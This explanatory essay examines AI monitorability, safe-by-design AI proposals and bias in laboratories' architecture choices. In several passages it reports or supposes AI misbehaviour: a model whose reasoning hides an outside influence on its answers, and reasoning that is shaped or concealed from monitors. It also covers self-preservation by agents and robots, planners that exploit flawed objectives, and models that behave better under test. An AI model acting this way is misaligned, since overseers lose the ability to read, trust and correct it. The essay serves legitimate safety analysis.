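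OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, who co-wrote the 2025 warning, replied that Astra's depth was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That would leave little room for extensive looping. Raschka thinks Astra probably does use loops but notes that OpenAI has not confirmed it. Some of the alarm also came from the mistaken belief, stated by Kahn, that a looped model's only output in natural language is its final answer. Ouro often wrote thousands of tokens of reasoning in the tests by Wang and colleagues, and Astra writes chains of thought too.

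OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is nevertheless substantially harder to monitor than its predecessor's, mostly because Astra writes shorter and less informative chains of thought and sometimes writes almost nothing. Much of the gap disappeared when OpenAI compared chains of similar length, but it remained in two sets of tests, one of them about health questions. In the health tests, an outside influence changed Astra's answers, but Astra justified them in its reasoning as if it had reached them independently. Monitors given only Astra's actions did better than they had with GPT-5.6 Sol, while those given everything generally did worse.

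AISI also estimated that Astra, without writing out any reasoning, can solve mathematics problems that would take a person about 31 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that Astra's figure may be too high if it had seen some of the problems in training. Astra also has more control over its written reasoning. When OpenAI told models to follow an odd rule in their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters, Astra complied in 60.9 percent of medium-length chains of reasoning and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 percent. This matters because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide it.

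None of this establishes that the architecture is responsible. OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause the increase in control. It found that control grew especially during reinforcement learning, when the architecture stays fixed, which suggests that training plays a large part. OpenAI's statement about control doesn't cover the whole decline in monitorability, but Pachocki said the wider trend was also happening for reasons "not contingent on architecture changes". Raschka suggests that reasoning is shorter because more capable models make fewer mistakes and need less text to correct them. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, uses about 80 percent more tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol for similar results, but few people would call Sol dangerously opaque because it uses fewer tokens.

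OpenAI has a commercial interest in this explanation, and outsiders can't check it without a version of Astra that has the same training but a different architecture. The critics don't have that evidence either. The Ouro results make it plausible that more computation between tokens contributed to Astra's decline, but they come from models of at most 2.6 billion parameters and can't show how much of the decline this extra computation would explain.

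### Could overseers read the internal state instead?

Losing the written trace would matter less if people could read a model's internal state directly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, argues that interpretability methods can't yet replace chain-of-thought monitoring. Until they can, it says, developers should count the harm to monitoring as a significant drawback of latent reasoning.

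A small experiment shows how a replacement could seem to work when it doesn't. In *When Depth Adds Nothing*, Fatima trained a looped model of 2.3 million parameters on a task whose input sometimes leaked information about the reward. She then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors, at every loop. They performed perfectly, but so did probes on the model before its reinforcement learning and probes given only the input. The leak was visible in the input, so the probes' success didn't depend on the model's reasoning. Without these controls, the probes would have looked like a successful way to monitor latent reasoning.

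The startup Pathway claims that the internal state of its architecture, BDH, is readable by design. Pathway's paper *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) describes BDH as a recurrent model in which only a small share of the neurons are active at any time. Its working memory consists of the strengths of the connections between neurons, which the paper calls synapses. The paper reports that individual synapses grow stronger when the model reads about a particular concept, such as a currency. If this held for a large model, an overseer could see which concepts the model was using even when it produced no written reasoning. BDH would then combine latent reasoning with more transparency than a transformer offers.

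So far, the evidence is much weaker than the claim. It comes from Pathway's own experiments on models of at most about a billion parameters, and it isn't clear that anyone outside the company has repeated the analysis, though Pathway has released code, so others could try. The models have so many synapses that a search will find some that match almost any concept by chance, so an outside tester would have to check the matches on new text. The tester would also need to run the same search on a transformer with the same training, and to switch off the "currency" synapse to see whether the model gets worse at handling currencies. Even a successful test would cover only single concepts, so an overseer could learn that a model is processing something about money but not whether it is planning to steal.

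## How are proposals for AI that is safe by design judged?

Three well-known proposals would make safety part of an AI system's design instead of testing for it afterwards. Guaranteed safe AI would check a system's outputs against a mathematical model of the world before they take effect. Scientist AI would explain and predict without having goals of its own. Objective-driven AI would choose its actions by how well they satisfy built-in objectives. Only objective-driven AI is strictly a rival architecture, since the other two could contain a transformer. No complete system of any of these kinds appears to exist, so critics have to judge the proposals by their arguments.

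### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) defines a guaranteed safe system by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier checks whether the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Suppose an AI schedules power stations for an electricity grid. The world model describes how demand, generators and cables behave, and the specification forbids overloading any cable. The AI proposes a schedule along with a proof that it meets the specification, and a "gatekeeper" program lets the schedule through only if the proof is correct. The AI can be as opaque as any large transformer, because the gatekeeper examines only its proposals. The guarantee can also be a limit on the probability of harm:

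$$P(\text{violation} \mid \text{world model is right}) \le \varepsilon$$

Andrew Dickson, one of the main critics, objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the computer that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their proof covered only the logic of its design, so it could not rule out a faulty transistor or a bad landing. Dickson thinks most serious AI risks are far harder to model. He argues that proving a DNA synthesis machine will never make a dangerous virus would require simulating the virus in a human body, which is well beyond current science. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic makes a similar argument in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, where he points out that biologists don't know the function of about 40 percent of human RNA.

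A little probability theory shows why this matters. If $\delta$ is the chance that the world model is wrong in a way that affects safety, the total risk can be as high as

$$P(\text{violation}) \le \varepsilon + \delta$$

If the proof limits the risk to one in a million but the model has a 1 percent chance of omitting something important, the limit on the total risk is still about 1 percent, and a stronger proof would hardly lower it.

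Nora Ammann replied to both critics in early 2025 with *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She argues that a world model doesn't have to be exact, as long as everything it implies is true. A model that predicts only that a machine will stay below 50 degrees is vague, but it is enough to prove that the machine won't overheat at 60. For the DNA machine, she suggests checking whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and rejecting the sequence if one could. The check would also block some useful gene therapies and miss viruses that attack crops, and she admits that it is too hard to do for now.

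Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, defends the DNA example differently in a comment on Ammann's reply. He would have a biosafety board approve a list of safe sequences. Engineers would then need to prove only that the machine refuses everything else. His version is much easier to specify, but it leaves the hard biological judgement to people.

Dickson also overstates what the proposal promises. He thinks its advocates claim a failure rate of zero, but Martinez Suñe points out that the 2024 paper allows specifications that contain probabilities.

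Ammann would deal with errors in the world model by adding a simple backup controller and a monitor that compares the model's predictions with what happens. In the grid example, the verifier would then only have to prove that the grid will stay, for the next couple of steps, in a state from which the backup can recover, rather than prove that the AI's whole plan is safe. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but thinks it would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee. That seems too harsh, since a proof reduces $\varepsilon$ and a monitor limits the damage from $\delta$. But he has a point about the name, because "guaranteed" suggests a certainty that the combined system wouldn't have.

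A harder dispute is over where the method would apply. Ammann thinks it suits well-understood areas such as power grids and supply chains but is a poor fit for chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates discuss closed domains when asked whether the method is feasible, and general AI when asked why it matters. Another commenter asked how anyone could model human psychology well enough to prove that an AI won't manipulate people. Ammann answers that many narrow applications could add up to broad coverage, and that verified software would limit the damage any AI could do. This is a reasonable case for funding the research, but narrow applications and verified software don't make a general-purpose assistant safe.

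### What happened to ARIA's programme?

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has backed this approach with £59 million, in a programme that began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, the 2024 paper's lead author. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to help persuade governments and companies to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Nine teams began work on applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes one application that would coordinate millions of electric vehicles, heat pumps and other devices on the British grid.

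ARIA has since changed much of this plan. In November 2025 it dropped a competition to choose a team to develop specialised AI for the programme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that he had expected to select no team, because general models would soon have most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to its verification tools. It later cancelled the second round of physical applications but let existing projects finish. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had assumed that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, and rapid progress had proved this wrong.

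Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as director, gives another reason in her May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA has postponed much of the work that would have tested whether guarantees can extend to the physical world, which is the claim its critics dispute most. None of this shows that guarantees for a power grid are impossible.

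The programme now concentrates on cybersecurity, where modelling is easier because software already follows exact rules. An earlier American programme showed that this can work. According to Ammann, its verified components, including an operating-system kernel called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. Such proofs have taken experts a lot of time, and AI could make them much quicker to produce. In late 2026, Google DeepMind used AI agents to verify parts of the Signal messaging protocol in a four-week project. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that the system found no new flaws but detected known ones in older versions. The project didn't cover the whole Signal app.

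ARIA's new teams will build and verify security products, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. A separate team will then try to break the products. This will be a real test, because the attackers can exploit anything the specification omits. Ammann concedes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that a proof is only as good as its specification and assumptions. Even if the products survive, that won't settle the main dispute, because Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds already support verified software but doubt that it can replace other work on AI safety.

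### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, thinks the danger of AI comes from its goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) cites experiments in which AI agents deceived people or tried to preserve themselves. It proposes an alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain what it observes and answer questions but not act. Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, argues that a system can understand the world without preferring one outcome over another. Scientist AI would have neither the goals nor the means to act that agency requires.

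Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for ordinary agents. SiliconANGLE's *AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio launches nonprofit LawZero AI lab* (2025) describes how the system would estimate the probability that an agent's next action is harmful and block the action if the estimate is above a threshold. For example, if an agent proposed 100,000 actions, ten of them harmful, and the guardrail caught nine of the ten but also blocked 1 percent of the harmless ones, it would block about 1,000 harmless actions and let one harmful action through. A lower threshold would catch more harmful actions but block more harmless ones. The guardrail's value depends on how accurate the predictor is, and having no goals doesn't make it accurate.

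The obvious objection is that people can turn predictions into actions. A fraudster could write a short program that uses the predictor to find which of 100 messages is most likely to persuade a bank clerk to transfer money. The program sends that message, adds the clerk's reply to the predictor's input and repeats the process. The predictor still has no goal, but together with the program it is an agent that commits fraud. The predictor supplies the understanding, which is the hard part, and the goal and the means to act are easy to add.

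Omohundro answers a version of this objection in his comment on Ammann's reply, after Hatfield-Dodds called AI without agency unstable and uncompetitive. He accepts that people may turn tools into agents, and wants gatekeepers to control what any AI can do in the world. For Scientist AI, a developer could keep the model on its own servers and have it estimate the harm of its answers before releasing them. That would probably stop crude frauds. But the safety would then come partly from access controls, which could also protect an ordinary transformer and would fail if someone stole the model.

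The predictor might also acquire goals by accident. If it forecasts that a bank will fail and customers believe it, they may withdraw their money and make the forecast come true. A system trained to forecast accurately could learn to make forecasts that bring about the events they predict. In July 2026, LawZero published a mathematical argument about hidden goals, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents it as a framework for honest predictors that pursue no goals of their own. Such an argument can address accidental goals if a real network comes close enough to the mathematical ideal, but it can't prevent a user from giving the predictor a goal.

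LawZero is small for such an ambitious project. It launched in June 2025 with 15 staff and $30 million, which Bengio expected to last about 18 months. That August it received a grant from the Gates Foundation (LawZero, 2025). In July 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) called essential for training and evaluating core parts of Scientist AI at scale. A full comparison with the leading agents was therefore still some way off.

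### Objective-driven AI

LeCun would keep the goals but build them into the architecture. In the slides for a lecture, LeCun (2023) describes reasoning and planning as "energy minimization", which here means a search for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. A world model $f$ predicts the state $s_t$ that follows each action $a_t$, and a cost module $C$ gives every predicted state a number. In simplified form, the system chooses

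$$a^*_{1:T} = \arg\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} C(s_t), \qquad s_t = f(s_{t-1}, a_t)$$

In a 2022 paper, LeCun describes a cost module with a fixed part, the intrinsic cost, and a trainable part that learns to estimate future intrinsic costs. He suggests that the intrinsic cost could be high when a robot is damaged or low on power, and low when it explores something new or sees happy people nearby. Neither training nor outsiders could change the intrinsic cost, which should keep the system from drifting toward bad behaviour. The safety argument is that such a system does what its objectives favour, so people can control it by choosing the right objectives.

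Steven Byrnes, a researcher who works on how to give AI such motivations, agrees that the right objectives might make the system safe. But he argues in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody knows how to write them. A robot that wants to avoid running out of power has a reason to resist anyone who might not recharge it. Removing this drive wouldn't solve the problem, because a robot that wants to design a better solar cell also has to keep running to finish the design.

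LeCun also suggests drives for empathy, but so briefly that Byrnes had to guess how they would work. Byrnes imagines people rating video clips by whether the humans in them seem happy, and a network learning to predict these ratings. The developer then freezes the network and puts it into the cost module. An AI with this objective could get excellent scores by strapping people to beds and drugging them until they praised it. It might also make strange videos that the network mistakenly scores highly.

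Planning makes such errors much more dangerous. Suppose the network rates 999,999 out of a million plans correctly but gives one terrible plan the best score. A system that compared all million plans would choose the terrible one every time, while a system that picked at random would almost never choose it. LeCun's fixed intrinsic cost would prevent drift but also keep the system from learning to correct the error.

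Byrnes anticipates the objection that LeCun wrote a broad vision in which every component was still a sketch. He answers that motivation is different from the other details, because biologists planning to create a new intelligent species should first work out how to make it care about people. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a response to Byrnes, suggests changes to LeCun's design. It concedes that the design isn't provably safe but notes that the same is true of training language models on human feedback. That is a fair complaint about double standards, but it doesn't support LeCun's claim that his design would be controllable. Byrnes's worrying examples also rest on guesses. They show that LeCun's safety argument is incomplete, but they don't establish that every objective-driven system would be dangerous.

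LeCun now has far more money to develop his ideas than Bengio had at LawZero's launch. In March 2026 his company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion. Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) reports that AMI promises technology better at navigating the real world than products like ChatGPT. That promise is about capability, and the investment is no evidence about safety. If AMI builds a better planner, Byrnes's problem will become more urgent, because a better planner is also better at finding mistakes in its objectives.

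### Could these designs compete, and who would accept the cost?

Even a sound safety argument makes little difference if nobody uses the system. Critics therefore also ask whether these designs can perform as well as ordinary AI and whether developers would accept the extra work and expense.

| Proposal | What could make it less capable | What a developer would have to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed safe AI | It works only where people can model the consequences | Expert time for models and specifications, and the loss of useful actions that it can't prove safe |
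| Scientist AI | It answers questions but leaves the acting to people or other systems | As a guardrail, extra computation for every action, plus false alarms |
| Objective-driven AI | Its world model has to predict well enough for planning | A new architecture, without most of the software and experience built up around transformers |

Hatfield-Dodds thinks relying on verified tools instead of generally capable AI would be uncompetitive. ARIA's experience partly supports him, since general models improved so quickly that specialised ones no longer seemed worth funding. But the same progress made verification easier, and Ammann's programme now relies on general models to write proofs that a small, trusted program can check. Better transformers could therefore help guaranteed safe AI, whereas objective-driven AI has to compete with them.

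Whether a safety guarantee is worth its drawbacks also depends on the customer. Most chatbot users probably wouldn't pay for a mathematical proof. But the Oxford researchers say grid operators have not adopted a promising kind of AI because it lacks safety guarantees. Such customers could choose a less capable system that has a guarantee. This gives guaranteed safe AI a plausible market, but in areas where the risks from general-purpose AI are not the main concern.

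### Do transformer developers face the same questions?

The developers of the leading transformers have answered the questions about capability and cost by selling their products, but their safety claims are still open to dispute. These claims rest mostly on tests, with further training or filters to fix the faults found. They depend on a model behaving in use much as it did in the tests. Ammann objects that no set of tests can cover every possible input, so the developers' argument has a gap between tests and use, much like the one between a world model and the real world.

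In December 2025 AISI, the British institute that later tested GPT-6 Astra, reported that testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined. But Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports that the time AISI's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safety rules across many requests, had risen from minutes to several hours over several generations of models.

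Independent checks of published safety research seem to be rare. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) examined ten papers on AI alignment and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or outside attack on its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. The sample is tiny, and Navaie classified the papers alone. His margin of error allows for up to 28 percent of papers citing such a check, which would still be low for a field whose claims matter this much.

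In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of testing each other's models. Each company used its own safety tests, and both relaxed some of the external safeguards on their models to allow the testing. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than its Claude models to help simulated users with harmful projects, while OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Claude overall. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models refused far fewer but gave more wrong answers.

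The exchange was useful because each company had an incentive to find faults that the other might have missed. It also showed that results depend on the test, since a model that often refuses to answer can look careful on one test and unhelpful on another. But the companies tested models that were already on sale, and they chose what to publish. Two competitors that exchange tests by agreement are also less independent than an evaluator who can demand access.

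Outside experts lacked such access in the 2026 dispute over why GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor, so they could challenge OpenAI's explanation but not check it. Even AISI can't count on testing every model, because its access depends on voluntary agreements. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. In October the British government confirmed that AISI was testing other new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

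### Comparing a record with an argument

An unbuilt system can look safer than the evidence allows because it has no record of failures, while deployed transformers have a long public one. If a system passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about $3/n$. After 3,000 tests without a failure, that limit is 0.1 percent. With no tests, there is no limit below 100 percent, however good the argument for the design.

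Testing alone isn't enough for deployed systems. By the same formula, a developer would need about three million tests without a failure to support a claim of less than one failure in a million, and the tests would have to resemble real use. Attackers look for cases that nobody tested, and a capable model might behave better when it recognises a test. A formal argument could in principle cover cases that tests miss, which is the best reason to take the three proposals seriously before anyone has built them.

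Critics can also be unfair to a new design by demanding a proof of safety when no transformer has one. It would be fairer to compare the evidence both sides could produce now. LawZero could run an early predictor and an ordinary transformer as guardrails for the same agent, then count the harmful actions each one missed and the harmless ones it blocked. AMI could publish a proposed set of objectives and invite outsiders to search for terrible plans that score well. Either test could expose a fault before the system is finished, while the design is still easy to change.

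## Does money already spent tilt the judgement?

Laboratories that stay with transformers have already spent heavily on them. *Beyond transformers* (2026), an essay by the investment firm N47, puts the price of a single training run at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at hundreds of millions of dollars. Readers may reasonably suspect that people who have spent so much can't judge a rival design fairly.

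Critics who complain that a laboratory has too much invested in transformers may mean its sunk costs, which shouldn't affect its next decision. They may instead mean assets such as attention software, which the laboratory should consider because they would be expensive to replace. They may also mean that the people who chose transformers want to have been right. This wish is a bias, and it may be why people consider sunk costs at all.

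### A hypothetical decision

Suppose a laboratory spends $500 million a year on computing and a challenger would save 20 percent of that, or $200 million over two years. To get the saving, the laboratory has to rewrite its software and risk a $100 million training run. If the run fails, it goes back to transformers and has lost the money for both. The expected gain is

$$G = (1-p)S - R - pF$$

where $S$ is the saving, $R$ the cost of rewriting the software, $F$ the cost of the failed run and $p$ the chance that it fails.

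| Cost of rewriting | Chance of failure | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | 10% | $130 million |
| $40 million | 60% | −$20 million |
| $120 million | 10% | $50 million |
| $120 million | 30% | −$10 million |

The same challenger is worth adopting in two of these cases and not in the others. Sunk costs don't appear in the formula, and a manager would probably notice if someone added them. Bias is more likely to enter through $p$, because nobody knows its value. If rewriting costs $120 million, the laboratory should switch as long as the chance of failure is below about 27 percent. An impartial manager might estimate it at 23 percent and switch, while one who had championed transformers might estimate it at 30 percent and stay, even though both did the arithmetic correctly.

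### The sunk cost experiments

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, found that college students were more willing to fund a project when money had already been spent on it. They asked students to imagine running an airline. In one version, a $10 million project to build a plane that radar can't detect was 90 percent complete when another firm began selling a faster, more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the remaining money. Other students read that an employee had suggested starting such a plane with the company's last $1 million of research funds, and only 10 of 60 agreed.

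They then gave each story to a new group of students and asked for the plane's chance of financial success. Students who read that the company had already spent the money put the chance at 41 percent on average, and the others put it at 34 percent. Arkes and Blumer couldn't tell whether the higher estimate made people continue or whether people adopted it to justify continuing. The stories also differed in how complete the plane was, and people may want to finish a nearly complete plane whatever it has cost so far.

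Arkes and Blumer's question about a printing press is closer to the choice of an architecture, because the mistake would be to refuse something better. The owner of a printing company has just spent $200,000 on either delivery trucks or a new press. A week later, a bankrupt competitor offers a press for $10,000 that is 50 percent faster than the owner's current one and costs about half as much to run. In the truck version, 49 of 64 students accepted the offer, compared with only 43 of 81 in the press version. Some who refused in the press version explained that they already had a good, expensive new press. The result held when Arkes and Blumer removed a difference in speed between the two versions.

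In an experiment with real money, the first 60 people to buy season tickets at a university theatre paid the full $15 or got a random discount of $2 or $7. Arkes and Blumer analysed 54 of them, leaving out people who had come as couples. In the first half of the season, the full-price buyers used an average of 4.1 tickets each, and both discount groups used about 3.3. These differences were barely significant on a one-sided test, and there was no significant difference in the second half. Laboratories keep paying for new training runs, so they always have some recent spending to justify, even if the effect of sunk costs fades this quickly and spending on the transformers of 2020 should hardly matter today.

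Another of the experiments is weaker evidence than it looks. Students imagined that they had paid $100 for one ski trip and $50 for another that they expected to enjoy more, then found that both were on the same weekend. More than half (33 of 61) chose the $100 trip. But when Arkes and Blumer described the trips as free prizes with the same values, 44 of 86 students still chose the $100 trip. The students may have taken the higher price as a sign of a better trip. Arkes and Blumer's finding that economics teaching makes no difference relied on the same ski question, so it is doubtful too.

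Arkes and Blumer's explanation, that people don't want to look wasteful, has held up fairly well. Zhu and Feldman repeated three later experiments by Arkes on avoiding waste, with 659 online participants, and report in *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* that two replicated.

### Escalation of commitment

In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) studied the wish to justify an earlier choice through a role-playing exercise with 240 business students. Some of them chose which of a company's two divisions would receive research money, learned that the choice had turned out well or badly, and then divided a further sum between the two. They gave the division they had first chosen 64.8 percent of the new money after bad results, but 46.0 percent after good ones. This tendency to put more into a failing choice is known as escalation of commitment.

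Later researchers have had trouble reproducing Staw's result. In *Escalation Bias*, Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek (1993) adapted his case materials to decisions about advertising and product design, and made seven comparisons with 365 students in total. In five of them, students reinvested slightly less after bad results than after good ones, and in the other two the difference could easily have been chance. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021), which also tested 365 people, reports that participants favoured whichever projects looked more promising. FORRT's replication database entry, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists this failed replication and a mixed result from 2022. The most recent attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support.

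Armstrong and colleagues also point out that Staw's students didn't have enough information to tell which division was the better investment. A struggling division may be where extra money does the most good. So even where the effect appears, it doesn't show that anyone decided badly.

### Do laboratories decide like students?

The students read a short story and had no money or career at stake. A laboratory has months, a team of specialists and the option of running another test, which should make bad news harder to ignore. Experience may also help. In a similar experiment, petroleum geologists did the opposite of the students. The more dry wells a company had already paid for, the less willing they were to fund another. They also lowered their estimates of the next well's chances, so they apparently treated each failure as information.

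A research director, though, may have spent years on a design and defended it in public, which is a much stronger commitment than a student can form in 15 minutes. Staying with a bad choice can also be rational for a manager who doesn't want a failure on record, even when it harms the company.

Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester ran two experiments with innovation managers, whose work is closer to a laboratory's. They found that having persisted with a failing project affects managers' later commitment differently from having abandoned a promising one too early. This matters for architectures because a laboratory can make either mistake. It would be escalation to stick with either a weak transformer variant or a weak challenger that the laboratory had invented itself.

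Having someone else decide may reduce the bias. When Arkes and Blumer described the airline as another company instead of asking students to imagine running it, the share who would finish the plane fell from 85 to 64 percent. In *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, Dunegan, Barton and Duchon studied a working organisation and found conditional support for giving the later decision to someone who had not made the first one. A laboratory could let a team that built neither design choose between them.

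No study appears to have directly measured sunk-cost bias in decisions about AI architectures. Researchers could adapt the printing press question by showing engineers the same test results for a rival architecture and telling half of them, chosen at random, that their company had just finished an expensive transformer. The future costs would have to be identical in both versions. Until someone does this, claims that sunk costs bias laboratories' decisions rest on a loose analogy with students.

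### The hardware lottery

Past spending can also affect the evidence researchers judge. Sara Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea beats its rivals because it suits existing chips and software, even if it isn't the better idea.

The process starts with the chip. The chips that train language models have units that multiply large blocks of numbers very quickly, provided that the numbers arrive from memory fast enough. For each operation in a model, engineers write a program called a kernel, which sets how the chip divides up the work and when it fetches data. A transformer consists largely of big multiplications that keep these units busy. A design that updates its memory one token at a time leaves most of them idle, unless somebody finds a way to group the updates. The running time is

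$$t = \frac{N}{P\,u}$$

where $N$ is the number of operations, $P$ the most operations the chip can do per second and $u$ the share of that speed the kernel achieves.

Suppose a rival architecture needs half as many operations as a transformer, but its kernel reaches 20 percent of the chip's top speed while the transformer's reaches 60 percent. The rival then takes one and a half times as long. With a better kernel that reached 40 percent, it would take three quarters as long as the transformer. But if laboratories drop the design after the slow measurement, nobody has much reason to write that kernel, and the design continues to look slow.

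Hooker gives the example of capsule networks, an image-recognition design that ran slowly on AI chips. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that text diffusion could be the next design to be held back, if chip makers optimise their hardware for transformers. It adds that the effect also has a benefit, since researchers make faster progress when they concentrate on ideas they can test on the machines they have.

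The hardware lottery is hard to prove in any particular case. Supporters of almost any failed design can say that it would have won on different chips, and Hooker admits that it is difficult to model what would have happened. Speed on existing chips is also a real advantage to a company that has to pay for them, so a laboratory that picks the faster design isn't showing bias, even if the other design would be faster on a chip that nobody makes. This objection seems right about single laboratories, but every laboratory could make a sensible choice and the field could still leave a better design undeveloped.

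However, researchers can influence future hardware. Hooker criticises them for treating hardware "as a sunk cost", and *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) urges them to develop algorithms for future chips, which would also create a market for those chips. Researchers can also adapt a rival architecture to the hardware. *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the structure of modern linear attention lets a chip process chunks of text in parallel during training. The inventors of some of the designs that have done best against full attention therefore took the chips into account.

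### Do the chips lock laboratories in?

N47 goes further than Hooker and calls the computing clusters now under construction "transformer infrastructure". This is an exaggeration, because most of their chips can multiply matrices for any neural network, and hybrids such as Kimi K3 and Subquadratic's sparse attention already run on them. A company with a billion-dollar cluster could still use it after changing architectures, though perhaps less efficiently until it had good kernels.

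A chip that can run only transformers would be different, because it would lose much of its value if its owner switched to another architecture. N47 mentions such chips, made by the startup Etched, but its example weakens its argument. Decart, the company moving to these chips, builds world models, which N47 presents as an alternative to transformers. Decart's models presumably contain enough of the transformer to run on them.

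The price of a training run still matters, because a failed run that costs hundreds of millions of dollars raises $F$ in the formula above. That is a good reason for caution about an untested design, and it would apply equally to a new laboratory that had never spent anything on transformers.

### Converting a trained transformer

MiniMax's retreat from linear attention suggests that past spending doesn't decide these questions. So does a survey of 59 model releases by Tan and colleagues, which found that attention designs had become more varied. They selected the releases by hand and could include only what developers had disclosed. According to N47, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are all researching alternatives, a plausible but unsourced claim.

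Laboratories can also reuse a model they have already paid for through distillation, in which a new model learns to imitate an existing one. Li and colleagues used it to turn transformers of about 3 billion parameters into hybrids with linear Gated DeltaNet layers. They copied each transformer's weights and trained the new layers on 100 million tokens to reproduce the outputs of the attention layers they replaced. They then trained the whole model on 600 million tokens to match the original's next-token probabilities.

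To decide which layers should keep full attention, Li and colleagues first converted all of them. They then restored one layer at a time, retrained the model briefly and measured how much closer it came to the original. They say this search took 5 to 6 billion tokens, compared with 50 billion for a rival method, PostNAS. Their description seems to imply about 25 billion, from 36 layers at 700 million tokens each. Even that is less than 2 percent of the 1.4 trillion tokens on which Moonshot trained each of its comparison models. The true difference in computation is somewhat smaller, because the original model also has to process the text during distillation.

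The hybrids did almost as well as the originals on short questions of common sense, even with a single full-attention layer. Finding information in long texts was harder. These are their scores on RULER, in percent, for two other sizes of model:

| Original model | Full attention in every layer | In a third of the layers | In a quarter of the layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 87.4 | 69.5 | 54.1 |
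| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.5 | 91.1 | 85.8 |

The larger model lost much less, which is encouraging for laboratories with far larger models, but two sizes are too few to show a trend. The conversions of larger models described earlier also used far more text, from about 400 billion tokens for MiniMax's sparse-attention test model (13 percent of its training) to trillions for some of the company's failed sliding-window hybrids.

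When a trained transformer can be converted to a rival architecture, the money already spent on it makes switching cheaper, contrary to the sunk cost argument. But this helps only architectures that can reuse most of a transformer's weights, such as sparse attention and hybrids. A world model that learns from video can reuse little of a language model, so its developer must pay for nearly all of the training. A laboratory could therefore be open to new kinds of attention and still have a sound financial reason to avoid designs that differ more from the transformer.

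## Do reputation and training make experts underrate unfamiliar ideas?

Researchers with no money at stake may still misjudge a rival architecture because years of work on transformers have shaped their sense of what a good model looks like. Reputation could also matter if famous experts protect the ideas that made them famous, or if outsiders don't dare to compete with them. Most careful studies of these effects come from biology and medicine, where funders and journals keep records of thousands of judgements.

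### Novelty in a medical grant competition

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The reviewers were 142 accomplished researchers, only some of whom worked on the disease area in question. Each scored the likely impact of 15 of the 150 proposals from 1 to 10. The proposals were assigned at random, with the applicants' names removed.

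A librarian tagged every proposal with standard medical keywords. To measure how far a proposal was from an evaluator's expertise, Boudreau and colleagues compared its keywords with those of the evaluator's own papers. They measured novelty as the share of keyword pairs in the proposal that had never appeared together in the medical literature.

Evaluators were harsher on work close to their own. In the strictest analysis, scores were 0.86 points higher for the most distant pairings of evaluator and proposal than for the closest, with a margin of error from about 0.2 to 1.5. Proposals were assigned to evaluators at random, so differences in their quality can't explain this. Boudreau and colleagues did not find that evaluators were harshest on proposals that were both close to their own work and very novel, as would be expected if experts were marking down their rivals.

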